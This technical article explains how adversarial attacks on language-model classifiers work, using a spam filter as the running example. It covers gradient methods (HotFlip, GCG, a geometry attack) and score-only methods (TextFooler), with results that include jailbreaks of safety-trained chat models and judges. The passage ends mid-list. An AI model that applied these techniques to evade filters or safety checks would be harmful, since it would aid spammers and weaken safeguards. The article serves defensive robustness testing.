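# Testing Model Robustness with Full Access to Weights and Gradients, and What Tests Based Only on Confidence Scores Miss

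## What a robustness test measures and what the attacker is assumed to see

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model fail. Changing a few pixels can make an image classifier mistake one object for another, and swapping a few words can similarly mislead a text classifier. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model stays correct under such alterations, and a robustness test estimates it by searching for alterations that cause a failure. Researchers developed many of the methods on image classifiers and later applied them to large language models, which can classify text as well as write it.

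The results of the search depend on both the model and how much of it the searcher can see. Someone with a complete copy can calculate how the output responds to each part of the input, while an outsider can only send inputs and see the outputs. Many published tests of large models use only an outsider's access, even though the people who build and run these models could often use fuller access.

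### The spam filter and the changes a spammer may make

Suppose a company downloads an 8-billion-parameter open-weight language model to filter email. Open-weight means that the developer has published the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights). The company fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on examples of spam and legitimate mail, then serves the filter through an interface that returns a label and a confidence score, such as "spam, 0.97". *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) describes similar real classifiers. The researchers replaced the last layer of various language models with a classification head, trained some of them to recognise spam, and attacked them with a gradient-guided search. Even the smallest model, with 7.6 million parameters, was highly accurate on most of the classification tasks before any attack. Accuracy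 on ordinary mail is therefore little evidence of how well the company's filter will work once spammers start rewriting their messages.

To test for that, the company needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can spend. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats a threat model as part of any robustness claim, because without one the claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The spammer wants the filter to label spam as legitimate. The opposite error, sending a bank statement to the junk folder, annoys the recipient but doesn't help the spammer.

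Deciding what the spammer can change takes more thought. Image researchers usually cap the distance between the original and the altered picture, assuming that a small enough change leaves the true label intact. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, saw little point in such a cap for language models, since nobody inspects the prompts and an attack string may be as long and as strange as the model accepts. Spam is different, because a person has to read the message and act on it. A reasonable rule would let the spammer replace up to ten words, provided the offer and the link remain. Without such a rule, replacing the spam with a harmless message would count as a successful attack, even though the filter would be right to deliver that message.

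### Full, score-only and output-only access

In a threat model, the attacker's knowledge determines whether they can compute gradients. A model's loss is a number that measures how wrong its output is, and the gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when the input's numerical representation changes slightly. Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, because it takes a forward pass, which is one run of the model, followed by a backward pass through the same network. The attacker can then use the gradient to estimate which words are worth changing.

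*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines three levels of access that fit the spam filter well, but not every paper uses the same names for them. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) uses "grey-box" when the attacker can read output probabilities, while Nasr and colleagues include this case under "black-box".

| Access level | What the spammer has | Name in Nasr and colleagues | Name in Formento and colleagues |
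|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | Parameters and architecture; can compute gradients | White-box | White-box |
| Score-only access | The confidence score for each email sent | Black-box (with logits) | Grey-box |
| Output-only access | The label alone for each email sent | Black-box (generation only) | Black-box |

Full access also includes knowledge of any defence around the model. Carlini and colleagues take this from Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public except the key. Jain and colleagues use "grey-box" in yet another sense, for an attacker who lacks the model's parameters and key parts of the defence, so two results with the same label can rest on different assumptions.

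A tester can use more access than the attacker is assumed to have. Even if every spammer sees only scores, the company can compute gradients on its own filter and use what it finds to repair it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that full-access audits are more useful for finding problems even when the system will only be deployed as a black box. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *FlashRT*, also separate the attacker from the red-teamer, who attacks a system to find its weaknesses before others do. They give OpenAI and Google as examples of red-teamers with full access to their own models. The tester chooses how much access to use when searching for weaknesses, but can only predict how much an attacker will have. That prediction can be wrong, because the filter's base model is public and a spammer who guesses which one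 the company used can practise on a copy of it.

### Worst-case robustness as a property of the model

Let $f$ be the filter, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the test emails and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ their correct labels. Write $C(x_i)$ for the set of all permitted versions of email $x_i$, including the unaltered one. Worst-case robustness is then

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{x' \in C(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y_i\big].$$

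The bracketed term is 1 when the filter labels a version correctly and 0 when it does not. If the filter mislabels even one version in $C(x_i)$, the minimum for that email is 0, so the average is the share of emails the filter labels correctly under every permitted change. Carlini and colleagues give an equivalent method that takes the largest loss over the permitted changes to each input and averages it over inputs.

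The formula includes the filter, the emails, the labels and the permitted changes, but not the attacker. A spammer with a stolen copy of the parameters and a spammer who sees only labels face the same filter with the same weak points. Their access and budget affect only how many of those points each finds. This holds as long as the set of permitted changes, $C$, stays fixed. A tester with the parameters could also alter the model's internal representation directly, creating states that no actual email would produce, but this would enlarge $C$, so the test would measure something else. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) that such attacks may seem unrealistic because they require full access to the model, and describe them as mostly relevant to developers.

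Nobody can evaluate the formula by brute force. In a 100-word email with twenty acceptable synonyms for each word, there are more than $10^{26}$ ways to replace exactly ten words. A tester instead runs an attack $A$, which returns one permitted version $A(x_i)$ for each email, and reports robust accuracy, the share of emails that the filter still labels correctly:

$$R_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i)) = y_i\big].$$

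Since $A(x_i)$ is a member of $C(x_i)$, the minimum over $C(x_i)$ cannot exceed the value at $A(x_i)$. This is true for every email and so for the average, which gives $R_{\text{worst}} \le R_A$. The proof makes no assumption about how $A$ works. Every attack, with any level of access, yields an upper bound on worst-case robustness, and the two are equal only if the attack succeeds on every email where success is possible. (Schwinn and colleagues state the same result the other way up. They define the worst case as the largest change in the model's output, so in their notation attacks give a lower bound.)

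Suppose a spam filter catches 980 of 1,000 unaltered spam emails. A score-only search finds rewordings that get 180 of the 980 through, which leaves 800 and puts an upper bound of 80% on the filter's robust accuracy. A gradient search then gets 300 of the 980 through, including 100 that the score-only search had already beaten. Together the searches defeat 380, which lowers the bound to 60% even though the filter hasn't changed.

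So a successful attack proves that a failure exists, while an unsuccessful one shows only that this search, with this budget, did not find one. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, behind a filter that rejects improbable-looking text. With at most 100 search steps, the attack broke the model's refusals on 88.0% of 50 harmful requests, averaged over three runs. With up to 500 steps, it succeeded on 99.3%. A tester who stopped at 100 steps would have reported 12% robustness, nearly all of which disappears with a longer search. A small implementation mistake distorts the result far more. When the attack was optimised on one division of the text into tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) and evaluated on another, success at 100 steps fell to 9.3%, which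 would have made the same system look about 91% robust.

The weight a failed attack deserves depends on how hard the tester tried. Carlini and colleagues accept that the failure of a powerful and determined adversary is strong evidence of robustness. Random trials are much weaker evidence. Carlini's group calculates that a million of them have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. Mathematical certificates prove that no change within some distance can cause a failure, but the proven distances for language models are short. Chen and colleagues modified a safety detector built on GPT-4o so that it averages its decisions over randomly altered copies of the input, and the certificate for that detector covers about two token substitutions on average. Beyond that distance, a failed search doesn't prove that no successful attack exists.

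At equal budget, the strongest full-access attack does at least as well as the strongest score-only attack, because a tester with the parameters can ignore the gradients and run the score-only attack. Carlini and colleagues rely on this ordering when they say that robustness in a white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box adversaries, but not the reverse. The ordering may not hold for the particular attacks a tester runs, since a badly chosen gradient attack can do worse than a good score-only attack.

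### From costly gradients to understated risk

The case against relying on score-only tests has four steps:

1. Gradient attacks on large models are expensive.
2. Evaluators therefore assume score-only access, and test accordingly.
3. Practitioners, meaning the people and organisations that build, fine-tune, host or deploy a model, nevertheless hold its parameters and can compute its gradients.
4. Score-only results may therefore understate the risk that practitioners face.

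Steps 1 to 3 are empirical claims about what resources attacks require, why evaluators choose the tests they do, and who holds which models. Step 4 is partly a matter of logic, because the inequality above implies that a score-only result can overstate robustness. Whether it does so for a given model, and by how much a gradient search would correct it, are empirical questions.

Wang and colleagues call existing gradient-based attacks "prohibitively expensive" in computation and GPU memory for long inputs. *Invisible Hands* (2025) contains a similar complaint about models with billions of parameters, but it concerns attacks that corrupt the stored weights rather than the input. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024), however, Yang, Zheng and colleagues ran gradient-guided word replacement against fine-tuned text classifiers with up to 13 billion parameters, more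 than the spam filter has. They also complained that earlier robustness studies had looked only at inference and largely overlooked the weights and output scores.

The link between computing demands and score-only testing is much harder to document. The closest example is Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), *PromptRobust*, a benchmark of altered prompts, which used black-box attacks "due to their efficiency and no reliance on the model gradient". That choice also served to let the same attacks run on closed models. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) gives the more usual reason for score-only testing, that real attackers often see only confidence levels or labels, and describes full-access attacks as efficient. No published study seems to justify score-only testing solely by the compute that gradients require. The four steps are best read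 as a reconstruction from claims that different people have made separately.

Researchers who defend restricted access mostly cite secrecy. Jain and colleagues wrote that for language models "we should consider white-box robustness only an aspirational goal", and recommended concentrating on attackers who lack the parameters. Their stated reason was that OpenAI kept ChatGPT's parameters secret. Many models with public parameters had no safety training worth defending, and an attacker who held the weights could remove such training by fine-tuning, without needing adversarial inputs. They treated computation separately, limiting the attacker to 513,000 model evaluations spread over two models. They still examined a white-box variant of each defence they tested.

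These reasons apply better to chatbots than to the spam filter. The company has its own filter's parameters, regardless of what OpenAI does with ChatGPT's. A spammer who steals a copy of the filter and retrains it doesn't change the one on the company's server, so the spammer still needs an email that fools the original. The stolen copy would be very useful for finding one.

Nasr and colleagues disagree with Jain and colleagues about budgets too. They give the attacker a large amount of computation as a matter of principle, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. They would not say a defence has true complexity-theoretic security if a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours. Jain and colleagues see value in any defence that makes attacks dramatically more expensive. That value is real against a spammer with thin margins, but it depends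 on the spammer's finances, which the worst-case formula does not include.

Formento and colleagues also start from the secrecy of closed models, but they conclude that even score access is unrealistic for commercial services. They write that access to scores or input representations may once have been a reasonable assumption, but closed models have changed the threat model because users now get only generated text. Their own attack replaces the missing scores by prompting the model to state its confidence. If they are right, the realistic test for such services is output-only, and a score-only test assumes too much access. The spam filter's interface does return a score, so score-only access fairly describes what an ordinary customer has.

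Schwinn and colleagues treat the move away from full access as a loss. White-box evaluation used to be the norm, and they say it declined because the most capable and widely used models were proprietary and outside researchers did not have full access to them. Testing through an interface makes the worst case harder to estimate. It can also leave the tester unsure whether an improvement comes from the model or from an extra filter added by the provider, though a company testing its own filter has neither problem.

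*Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) describes a defender of a text classifier who sees only the returned probabilities, with no access to the weights and no budget for extra model calls. A business that rents its spam filter is in a similar position and would have to ask the supplier to run a gradient test. A practitioner who has the weights can test the filter more thoroughly, but having them does not in itself help a spammer. Whether real spammers could find the same failures depends on what they can see, how they can use the public base model and how long they are willing to try.

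The evidence is mixed on how much gradients help attacks on language models. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reported that gradient-informed attacks were slow and did not perform significantly better than black-box ones. Nasr and colleagues (2025) also found them unreliable and generally recommended searching over text directly. By contrast, in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), a gradient attack flipped a safety classifier's verdict in 21 of 30 cases, compared with 1 of 15 for a score-guided search. However, the score-guided search could only pick from a fixed library of wrappers, while the gradient attack composed a new 20-token suffix, so the difference cannot be attributed to gradients alone.

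## How an attack uses gradients to change a text

The spam filter first turns an email's words into numbers. It splits the text into tokens and looks up each one in its embedding matrix, a table with a row of several thousand numbers for every token in the vocabulary. That row is the token's embedding. Training sets the numbers, and tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar rows. After the lookup, the filter's layers use only arithmetic to turn the embeddings into a confidence score.

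Text is discrete, so a spammer can't move "free" one per cent of the way towards "complimentary". But the model's first layer can take a vector one per cent of the way from the first word's embedding to the second's, and this would change the output slightly. A gradient attack measures the rate of such changes and uses it to guess the effect of replacing the whole word.

### The first-order estimate

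When an email really is spam, the attack usually tries to increase the loss $L = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the filter gives the label "spam". At a confidence of 0.97, the loss is about 0.03. If the filter picks the more probable label, the label changes once $p$ drops below 0.5, which happens when the loss rises above about 0.69.

Write $e_i$ for the embedding of the $i$-th token. The gradient $\nabla_{e_i}L$ is a vector of the same length, and each of its entries gives the rate at which the loss would change if the matching entry of $e_i$ rose slightly while everything else stayed fixed. One forward pass and one backward pass produce this vector for every token in the email. The estimated effect of a swap is then

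$$\Delta L \approx \nabla_{e_i}L \cdot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}).$$

The term in brackets is the step from the old word's embedding to the new one's. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so it is high for a step in the direction of the gradient and negative for a step against it. This is called a first-order estimate because it keeps only the linear term of a Taylor expansion. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) gives the formula in this form, and *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) still uses it to find token swaps that would spoil a text as training data for a copycat model.

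With embeddings of only two numbers, the sum is easy to do by hand. Suppose the gradient at some word is $(0.8, -0.3)$ and the word's embedding is $(1, 0)$. The spammer is considering two replacements. One has the embedding $(0.5, -0.5)$, so the step is $(-0.5, -0.5)$ and the estimate is

$$0.8 \times (-0.5) + (-0.3) \times (-0.5) = -0.40 + 0.15 = -0.25.$$

The other has the embedding $(1.5, -0.2)$. Its step is $(0.5, -0.2)$, which gives

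$$0.8 \times 0.5 + (-0.3) \times (-0.2) = 0.40 + 0.06 = +0.46.$$

The spammer would try the replacement at $(1.5, -0.2)$, because by this estimate it raises the loss, while the other replacement makes the email look even more like spam.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) brought this estimate to text classifiers in a different form. It represents each character as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position of the chosen symbol and 0 everywhere else, and takes the gradient with respect to that vector. *ADAPT* (2026) explains why this works for tokens. Looking up a row of the embedding matrix gives the same result as multiplying the matrix by a one-hot vector, but only the multiplication has a derivative. By the chain rule, the derivative for symbol $b$ is $e_b \cdot \nabla_{e_i}L$. Subtracting the derivative for the current symbol $a$ gives $(e_b - e_a)\cdot\nabla_{e_i}L$,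 the formula above.

The method is useful because it can rank many swaps at once. A 100-token email and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allow about ten million single swaps, and computing the exact loss for each would take as many forward passes. Multiplying the embedding matrix by the gradient at each position gives an estimate for all of them after a single backward pass. To make several changes in a row, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search, which keeps the $b$ most promising partly edited texts at every step. Making $r$ changes takes on the order of $br$ forward and backward passes. Testing every swap exactly would multiply that number by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

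The main target was a news classifier that read text character by character. Changing one letter in the word "mood" changed the classifier's label for one article from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. When up to 10% of the characters could be changed, the search produced a wrong label with at least 90% confidence for over 90% of the articles.

Whole words proved much harder to swap. To preserve meaning, Ebrahimi's group allowed a replacement only if it had the same part of speech as the original and a cosine similarity above 0.8. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 for an identical direction. The group also left common function words unchanged. Under these rules, one or two swaps made a sentiment classifier mislabel only 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had labelled correctly. The gradients took as little computation as before,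 but the rules left few swaps to rank.

### Why the estimate can fail for a whole word

A gradient describes the loss at one point, and a swap lands some distance away. If the loss curves in between, the estimate will be off. Adding the next term of the Taylor expansion shows by how much. For a step $d$ from the current embedding,

$$\Delta L \approx \nabla_{e_i}L \cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H d,$$

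where the matrix $H$ describes the curvature. Take the promising replacement again, with $d = (0.5, -0.2)$, and suppose the loss bends downwards equally in every direction, with $H = -4I$ (here $I$ is the identity matrix). The second term is then $-2 \times (0.25 + 0.04) = -0.58$. The estimated gain of 0.46 becomes a loss of 0.12, and the swap helps the filter.

If the step were one-tenth as long, the first term would be 0.046 and would outweigh the curvature term of $-0.0058$, because the first term shrinks in proportion to distance and the curvature term shrinks with its square. An attacker on images can take steps this small by changing pixel values slightly, but the spammer can only use vectors that belong to actual tokens, and there may not be any that close.

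Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) report some evidence in *GlitchMiner* that distance matters in real models. They searched for glitch tokens, odd vocabulary entries that a model often can't repeat back, by using the same first-order formula to predict which tokens would make a model most uncertain. They applied the formula only to the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token. Enlarging the neighbourhood generally lowered the number of glitch tokens found among the first 1,000 picks, which they attribute to the approximation getting worse. This evidence is indirect, because they counted tokens found and did not plot the error of the estimate against distance. Glitch tokens also often cluster in embedding space, which might be another reason that searching nearby finds more of them.

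Two swaps can also interfere with each other. Each estimate assumes that the rest of the email stays the same, so after one replacement the gradients at the other words are out of date. Beam search recomputes the gradients after each change to avoid this. When Ebrahimi's group needed adversarial examples quickly for training, they instead applied all the top-ranked flips from one backward pass together, which weakened the attack.

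Another mismatch can arise when the attacker turns the tokens back into text, because the filter splits that text again and may produce different tokens from the ones the attack chose. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) found that this did little harm to its attack, and computed its results on the re-split text to be sure. Chen and colleagues, however, lost most of their attack's success to a mismatch of this kind. In both cases, the remedy is to run the final email through the complete filter, starting from raw text.

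These errors can't make an unsuccessful email count as a success if the tester makes that last check, but they can make the search miss emails that would have worked. Most attacks therefore use the estimate only to shortlist candidates, then measure the exact loss of each one with a forward pass. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses* did this for the 50 best-ranked tokens at each position because the "local first-order approximation is imperfect".

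### The geometry attack

The word-replacement attack that Yang and colleagues ran on fine-tuned classifiers comes from *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Wattenhofer, 2020), which developed it for smaller neural networks. Those networks turned a whole text into one vector, and a final layer chose the label by which side of a boundary the vector fell on. The attack looked for synonyms that moved the vector towards the boundary.

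Meng and Wattenhofer's attack ran DeepFool, an algorithm from image research, on the model's final layer to find a nearby point on the decision boundary. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that DeepFool treats the curved boundary as flat, using its slope at the current point, and computes the perpendicular step to that flat surface. It repeats this until it crosses the boundary. To choose which word to replace, the attack blanked out each word in turn and picked the one whose removal lowered the correct label's probability most. It then took synonyms for that word from the dictionary WordNet. Each synonym produced a new text vector, and the attack kept the synonym whose vector moved furthest in the direction of the boundary point.

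The attack fooled two kinds of network on 96% and 99% of film reviews after replacing about 3% of the words. On news articles, it succeeded 86% to 87% of the time but had to replace about 15% of the words. In one article about a convicted spammer, changing "slammer" to "jailhouse" cut the probability of the correct category from 99.8% to 8.7%.

Yang and colleagues adapted the attack to language models and gave the gradient a larger part. Applied to the spam filter, their procedure would run like this:

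1. **Gradient.** Compute the gradient of the loss at every word of the email. Where the filter splits a word into several tokens, average their gradients. The results show which words influence the loss most, and the attack picks one of those as its target.
2. **Candidate words.** Draw up a set of possible replacements for the target. The paper assigns this job to DeepFool, without explaining how a boundary-finding algorithm arrives at particular words.
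3. **Similarity filter.** Discard any candidate whose cosine similarity to the original word falls below a threshold.
4. **Projection.** Put each remaining candidate into the email, record how the embedding vector has moved, and project that movement onto the gradient. The projection is the length of the movement along the gradient's direction.
5. **Replacement.** Keep the candidate with the largest projection.
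6. **Repetition.** Recompute the gradient for the altered email and start again, for up to $N$ rounds.

When the vector is the input embedding, projection gives the same ranking as the first-order estimate, because it divides every estimate by the length of the gradient. In the worked example, that length is $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.85$, so the projections are $-0.25/0.85 \approx -0.29$ and $0.46/0.85 \approx 0.54$. The formula in the paper also takes the absolute value of the projection. Applied literally, it would choose a candidate at $-0.60$ over the one at $0.54$ and lower the loss. This is probably a slip in the notation, since the loss should rise with each round according to the surrounding text, and Meng and Wattenhofer's original kept the sign.

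### What Yang and colleagues found

The study tested 13 models from three families, all now several generations old. Google's T5 (60 million to 11 billion parameters) has an encoder that reads the text and a separate decoder that writes the answer. OPT (125 million to 13 billion) and Meta's Llama (7 and 13 billion) are decoder-only, meaning a single network does both jobs, as in most current chat models.

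Yang's group fine-tuned each model on five classification datasets. Two involve classifying text as positive or negative: IMDB contains film reviews, and SST-2 contains single sentences from reviews. The task in MRPC is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. AGNews has four news categories, and DBpedia has 14 types of encyclopedia entry. The main runs stored the weights at 8-bit precision and used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. This saved enough memory to fine-tune and attack the larger models on GPUs with 40 or 48 GB.

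Their attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack turns into errors. It came out as follows for the smallest and largest model in each family:

| Dataset | OPT-125m | OPT-13b | T5-60m | T5-11b | Llama-7b | Llama-13b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 23.0% | 15.0% | 84.9% | 66.0% | 13.5% | 13.0% |
| SST-2 | 15.9% | 18.5% | 73.0% | 76.7% | 15.3% | 15.7% |
| MRPC | 21.8% | 11.6% | 95.9% | 92.0% | 11.0% | 11.9% |
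| AGNews | 25.9% | 18.1% | 58.1% | 15.3% | 21.6% | 17.7% |
| DBpedia | 27.9% | 20.2% | 59.5% | 11.1% | 23.3% | 26.6% |

A practitioner could not have predicted a particular classifier's robustness from its size. On IMDB, the attack's success rate fell with each increase in OPT's size, but the pattern was less consistent on other datasets. On SST-2, OPT's rate fell steadily to 10.4% at 6.7 billion parameters, then rose to 18.5% at 13 billion. The 770-million-parameter T5, in the middle of its size range, was the least robust T5 model on SST-2 (94.0%) but the most robust on MRPC (77.7%). The two Llama models hardly differed on most tasks, and the larger one did worse on DBpedia.

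Two of the paper's T5 figures conflict with its other results. The main IMDB results list 66.0% for T5-11b. A later comparison lists 47.5% for that model and assigns the 66.0% row, identical in every column, to Flan-T5-11b, a version with extra training on instructions. One of the labels must be wrong. On AGNews, the paper reports that T5-11b's accuracy is 92.1% before the attack and 84.7% after it, which is a success rate of about 8% by the paper's own definition. The printed rate of 15.3% is 100% minus the accuracy after the attack.

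Yang and colleagues concluded that decoder-only models resist synonym attacks better than encoder-decoder ones. Their results show this by a wide margin on the three two-label tasks. On DBpedia the order reverses, and the attack succeeds less often against T5-11b than against any OPT or Llama model. The attack also replaced more words on IMDB for T5-11b (13.3%) than for OPT-13b (6.7%), so some of T5's apparent fragility could reflect a more heavily edited input.

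The fine-tuning variants mostly made no difference to the attack's success rate. With and without LoRA, the rate on IMDB was 83.1% and 83.5% for T5-770m, 18.6% and 18.5% for OPT-1.3b, and 16.8% and 16.5% for OPT-2.7b. When numerical precision was lowered from 16 bits to 8 and then 4, the rate stayed between 81% and 83% for T5-770m and between 18% and 19% for OPT-1.3b. This suggests that a company with a modest budget can test a compressed filter without getting a very different result. But these results come from three small models on one dataset, and a filter with 8 billion parameters might behave differently.

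Instruction training seemed to make T5 somewhat easier to attack at four of the five sizes, if the labels in that comparison are right. Yang's group also tried adding a classification head, an output layer with one score per label, instead of having the model write the label as a word. This raised the attack's success rate from 23.0% to 31.5% against OPT-125m, and from 16.4% to 17.6% at 6.7 billion parameters, the closest size to the spam filter.

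How many of these successes would matter in practice depends on whether the altered texts keep their meaning, and the paper's own examples cast doubt on that. In a restaurant review, "messed up" became "eventhough up". In a pair of sentences about roadworks, the attack changed a new culvert to "nouvelle drains" in one sentence and a "newer septic" in the other, so it is no longer obvious that the two sentences match. If they don't, the model was right to change its answer. Cosine similarity between embeddings is a weak guard against this, since words that appear in similar contexts can have different meanings. The spammer needs the offer to stay at least legible, so the company would have to read a sample of the successful emails before trusting the success rate.

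The study also does not compare the gradient attack with one that uses only confidence scores. It shows that full-access testing is feasible at this scale, but not how many of the failures a score-only attack would have missed.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

Most gradient tests of language models since then have used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to attack the safety training of chat models. GCG is a general method for searching over tokens, so it can be used for more than attacks. *ADAPT* uses it to find inputs that strongly activate a chosen part of a network.

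Each round starts with a backward pass. For every position that the attacker may edit, GCG ranks the vocabulary by the first-order estimate and keeps the top $k$ tokens. It then builds a batch of $B$ candidate texts, each made by replacing the token at one random position in the current text with a random token from that position's shortlist. A forward pass gives the exact loss of each candidate, and the one with the lowest loss becomes the current text. In the standard version this happens even if that candidate is worse than the text it replaces, so the loss can rise from one round to the next.

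*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* lets GCG edit ten tokens at the end of the input, with $k = 256$ and $B = 128$. In each round, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist up to 2,560 swaps, then checks 128 of them, about one in twenty, with forward passes. These checks account for most of the computation.

The gradient only proposes swaps in this scheme. A poor estimate wastes some forward passes, but the search fails only if the shortlists contain nothing useful, which does happen with some models and defences. Testers can also use GCG for more than adding nonsense to the end of a prompt. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) changed it to overwrite individual bytes inside a file and attacked Magika, an open-weight classifier that Gmail used to decide which malware scanner should examine an attachment. Changing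 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases. For the spam filter, a tester could similarly limit the editable positions to ten words of the email and the shortlists to acceptable synonyms.

### Later tests of fine-tuned classifiers

*Scaling Trends* is the closest successor to Yang's study. It applied GCG to classifiers made from Pythia models with up to about 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with up to about 14 billion. Its six classification tasks included IMDB and spam detection. On IMDB, ten rounds of GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and greater size gave the Qwen2.5 models no evident protection. So the irregular size trends that Yang's group saw with synonyms also appear with GCG, which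 appends arbitrary tokens to the text.

Adversarial training did help. In this method, the developer attacks the model, adds the successful and unsuccessful attempts to the training data with their correct labels, and trains again. On several tasks, five rounds with GCG examples cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Training small models on examples from a search that tried random tokens lowered GCG's success rate only from above 95% to somewhat below 75%, and larger models benefited less.

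*HotFlip* had found a similar pattern years earlier with its character-level news classifier. Training on gradient-guided changes reduced the attack's success from 98.2% to 69.3%, while training on random character changes reduced it only to 95.6%. The company therefore has a reason to compute gradients even if no spammer ever could. In *Scaling Trends*, however, models that had learned to resist ten hostile tokens at the end of a text remained vulnerable when the tokens came at the beginning.

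Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, tried to separate the effect of choosing a token swap well from the damage any swap does. They picked positions in a text at random and used gradients to shortlist 50 replacement tokens for each. They measured the effect of every shortlisted token with a forward pass and made the best swap if it raised the model's loss in predicting the text. As a control, they put a random token into each position the attack had changed. Across four GPT-2 models and two small Qwen2.5 models, the guided swaps did more damage to the output than the random ones.

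Some of that advantage must come from the forward passes, because the attack tried 50 tokens and kept the best, while the control used the first one drawn. A fairer control would draw 50 random tokens and keep the most damaging one. It would need no gradients, only the loss or a confidence score after each attempt.

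## How an attack works from confidence scores alone

A score-only attack works by trial and error. For example, a spammer sends an email through the filter, notes the spam score, changes a word and sends it again. Each attempt is one query, and score-only methods differ mainly in how they reduce the number of queries.

A 40-word message with 20 acceptable substitutes for each word has 800 possible single swaps, so a spammer needs 800 queries to measure the effect of every one. A tester with the model's parameters can estimate all 800 effects from a single gradient, although a query gives the actual effect of a swap. In both cases, accepting one swap makes the figures for the others out of date. Testing every remaining option before choosing a second swap takes the spammer another 780 queries, and choosing five swaps this way takes 3,800 in total.

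### Ranking words by deletion

It is cheaper to find out first which words matter. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, did this with an attack called TextFooler, which, like Meng and Wattenhofer's attack, removes each word in turn to see how far the score falls. If $F_y(X)$ is the score of the correct label $y$ for text $X$, the importance of word $w_i$ is

$$I_{w_i} = F_y(X) - F_y(X_{\setminus w_i}),$$

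where $X_{\setminus w_i}$ is the text without that word. If the deletion alone changes the label, the formula also adds the rise in the new label's score, which pushes the word up the ranking.

Suppose the filter gives the message a spam score of 0.97. Without "free" the score is 0.88, without "claim" it is 0.93, and without "Tuesday" it is still 0.97. The spammer starts with "free". Ranking all the words takes 40 queries, and attacking each word takes up to 20 more, so attacking five words takes at most 140 queries instead of 3,800. Jin and colleagues point out that an attacker with gradients can skip the ranking queries.

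For each word on the list, TextFooler collects up to 50 near-synonyms. It drops those with a different part of speech and those that move an embedding of the whole sentence too far from the original. These checks run on the attacker's computer and require no queries. The attack then queries the model with each remaining candidate. If any of them change the label, it picks the one of those closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most, if any does, and goes on to the next word.

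The main target was BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, fine-tuned separately for each dataset:

| Dataset | Average length (words) | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Average queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 166 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 357 |
| IMDB reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 1,134 |
| Fake news articles | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 4,403 |

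This works out to between five and eight queries per word, so the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the text's length. A message as long as the spammer's would take a few hundred.

The ranking is an imperfect guide to which words to replace, because deleting a word can affect the score differently from replacing it. A word can matter a great deal and still have no synonym that lowers the score. The ranking can also miss important words when one makes another redundant. If "free" and "prize" would each be enough to mark the message as spam, deleting either one barely changes the score, so both rank low. Gradients can have the same weakness.

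Jin and colleagues had people compare original and altered sentences, and reported that the meaning mostly survived. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked people about the individual word substitutions instead. They estimated that 96% to 99% of the texts altered by four such attacks on BERT did not preserve the meaning. Extra training on similar texts, together with a post-processing step, cut the success of the best attacks to below 5%. Some of the attacks that Hauser's group rejects would still count under the spam filter's looser rule, which requires only that the offer and the link stay intact, but not in a test that required true synonyms.

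### Random search

An attacker can also skip the ranking and simply guess. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, turned this into an efficient attack on image classifiers. The quantity it tries to lower is the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. Each round goes as follows:

1. Choose a square of pixels at a random position in the image.
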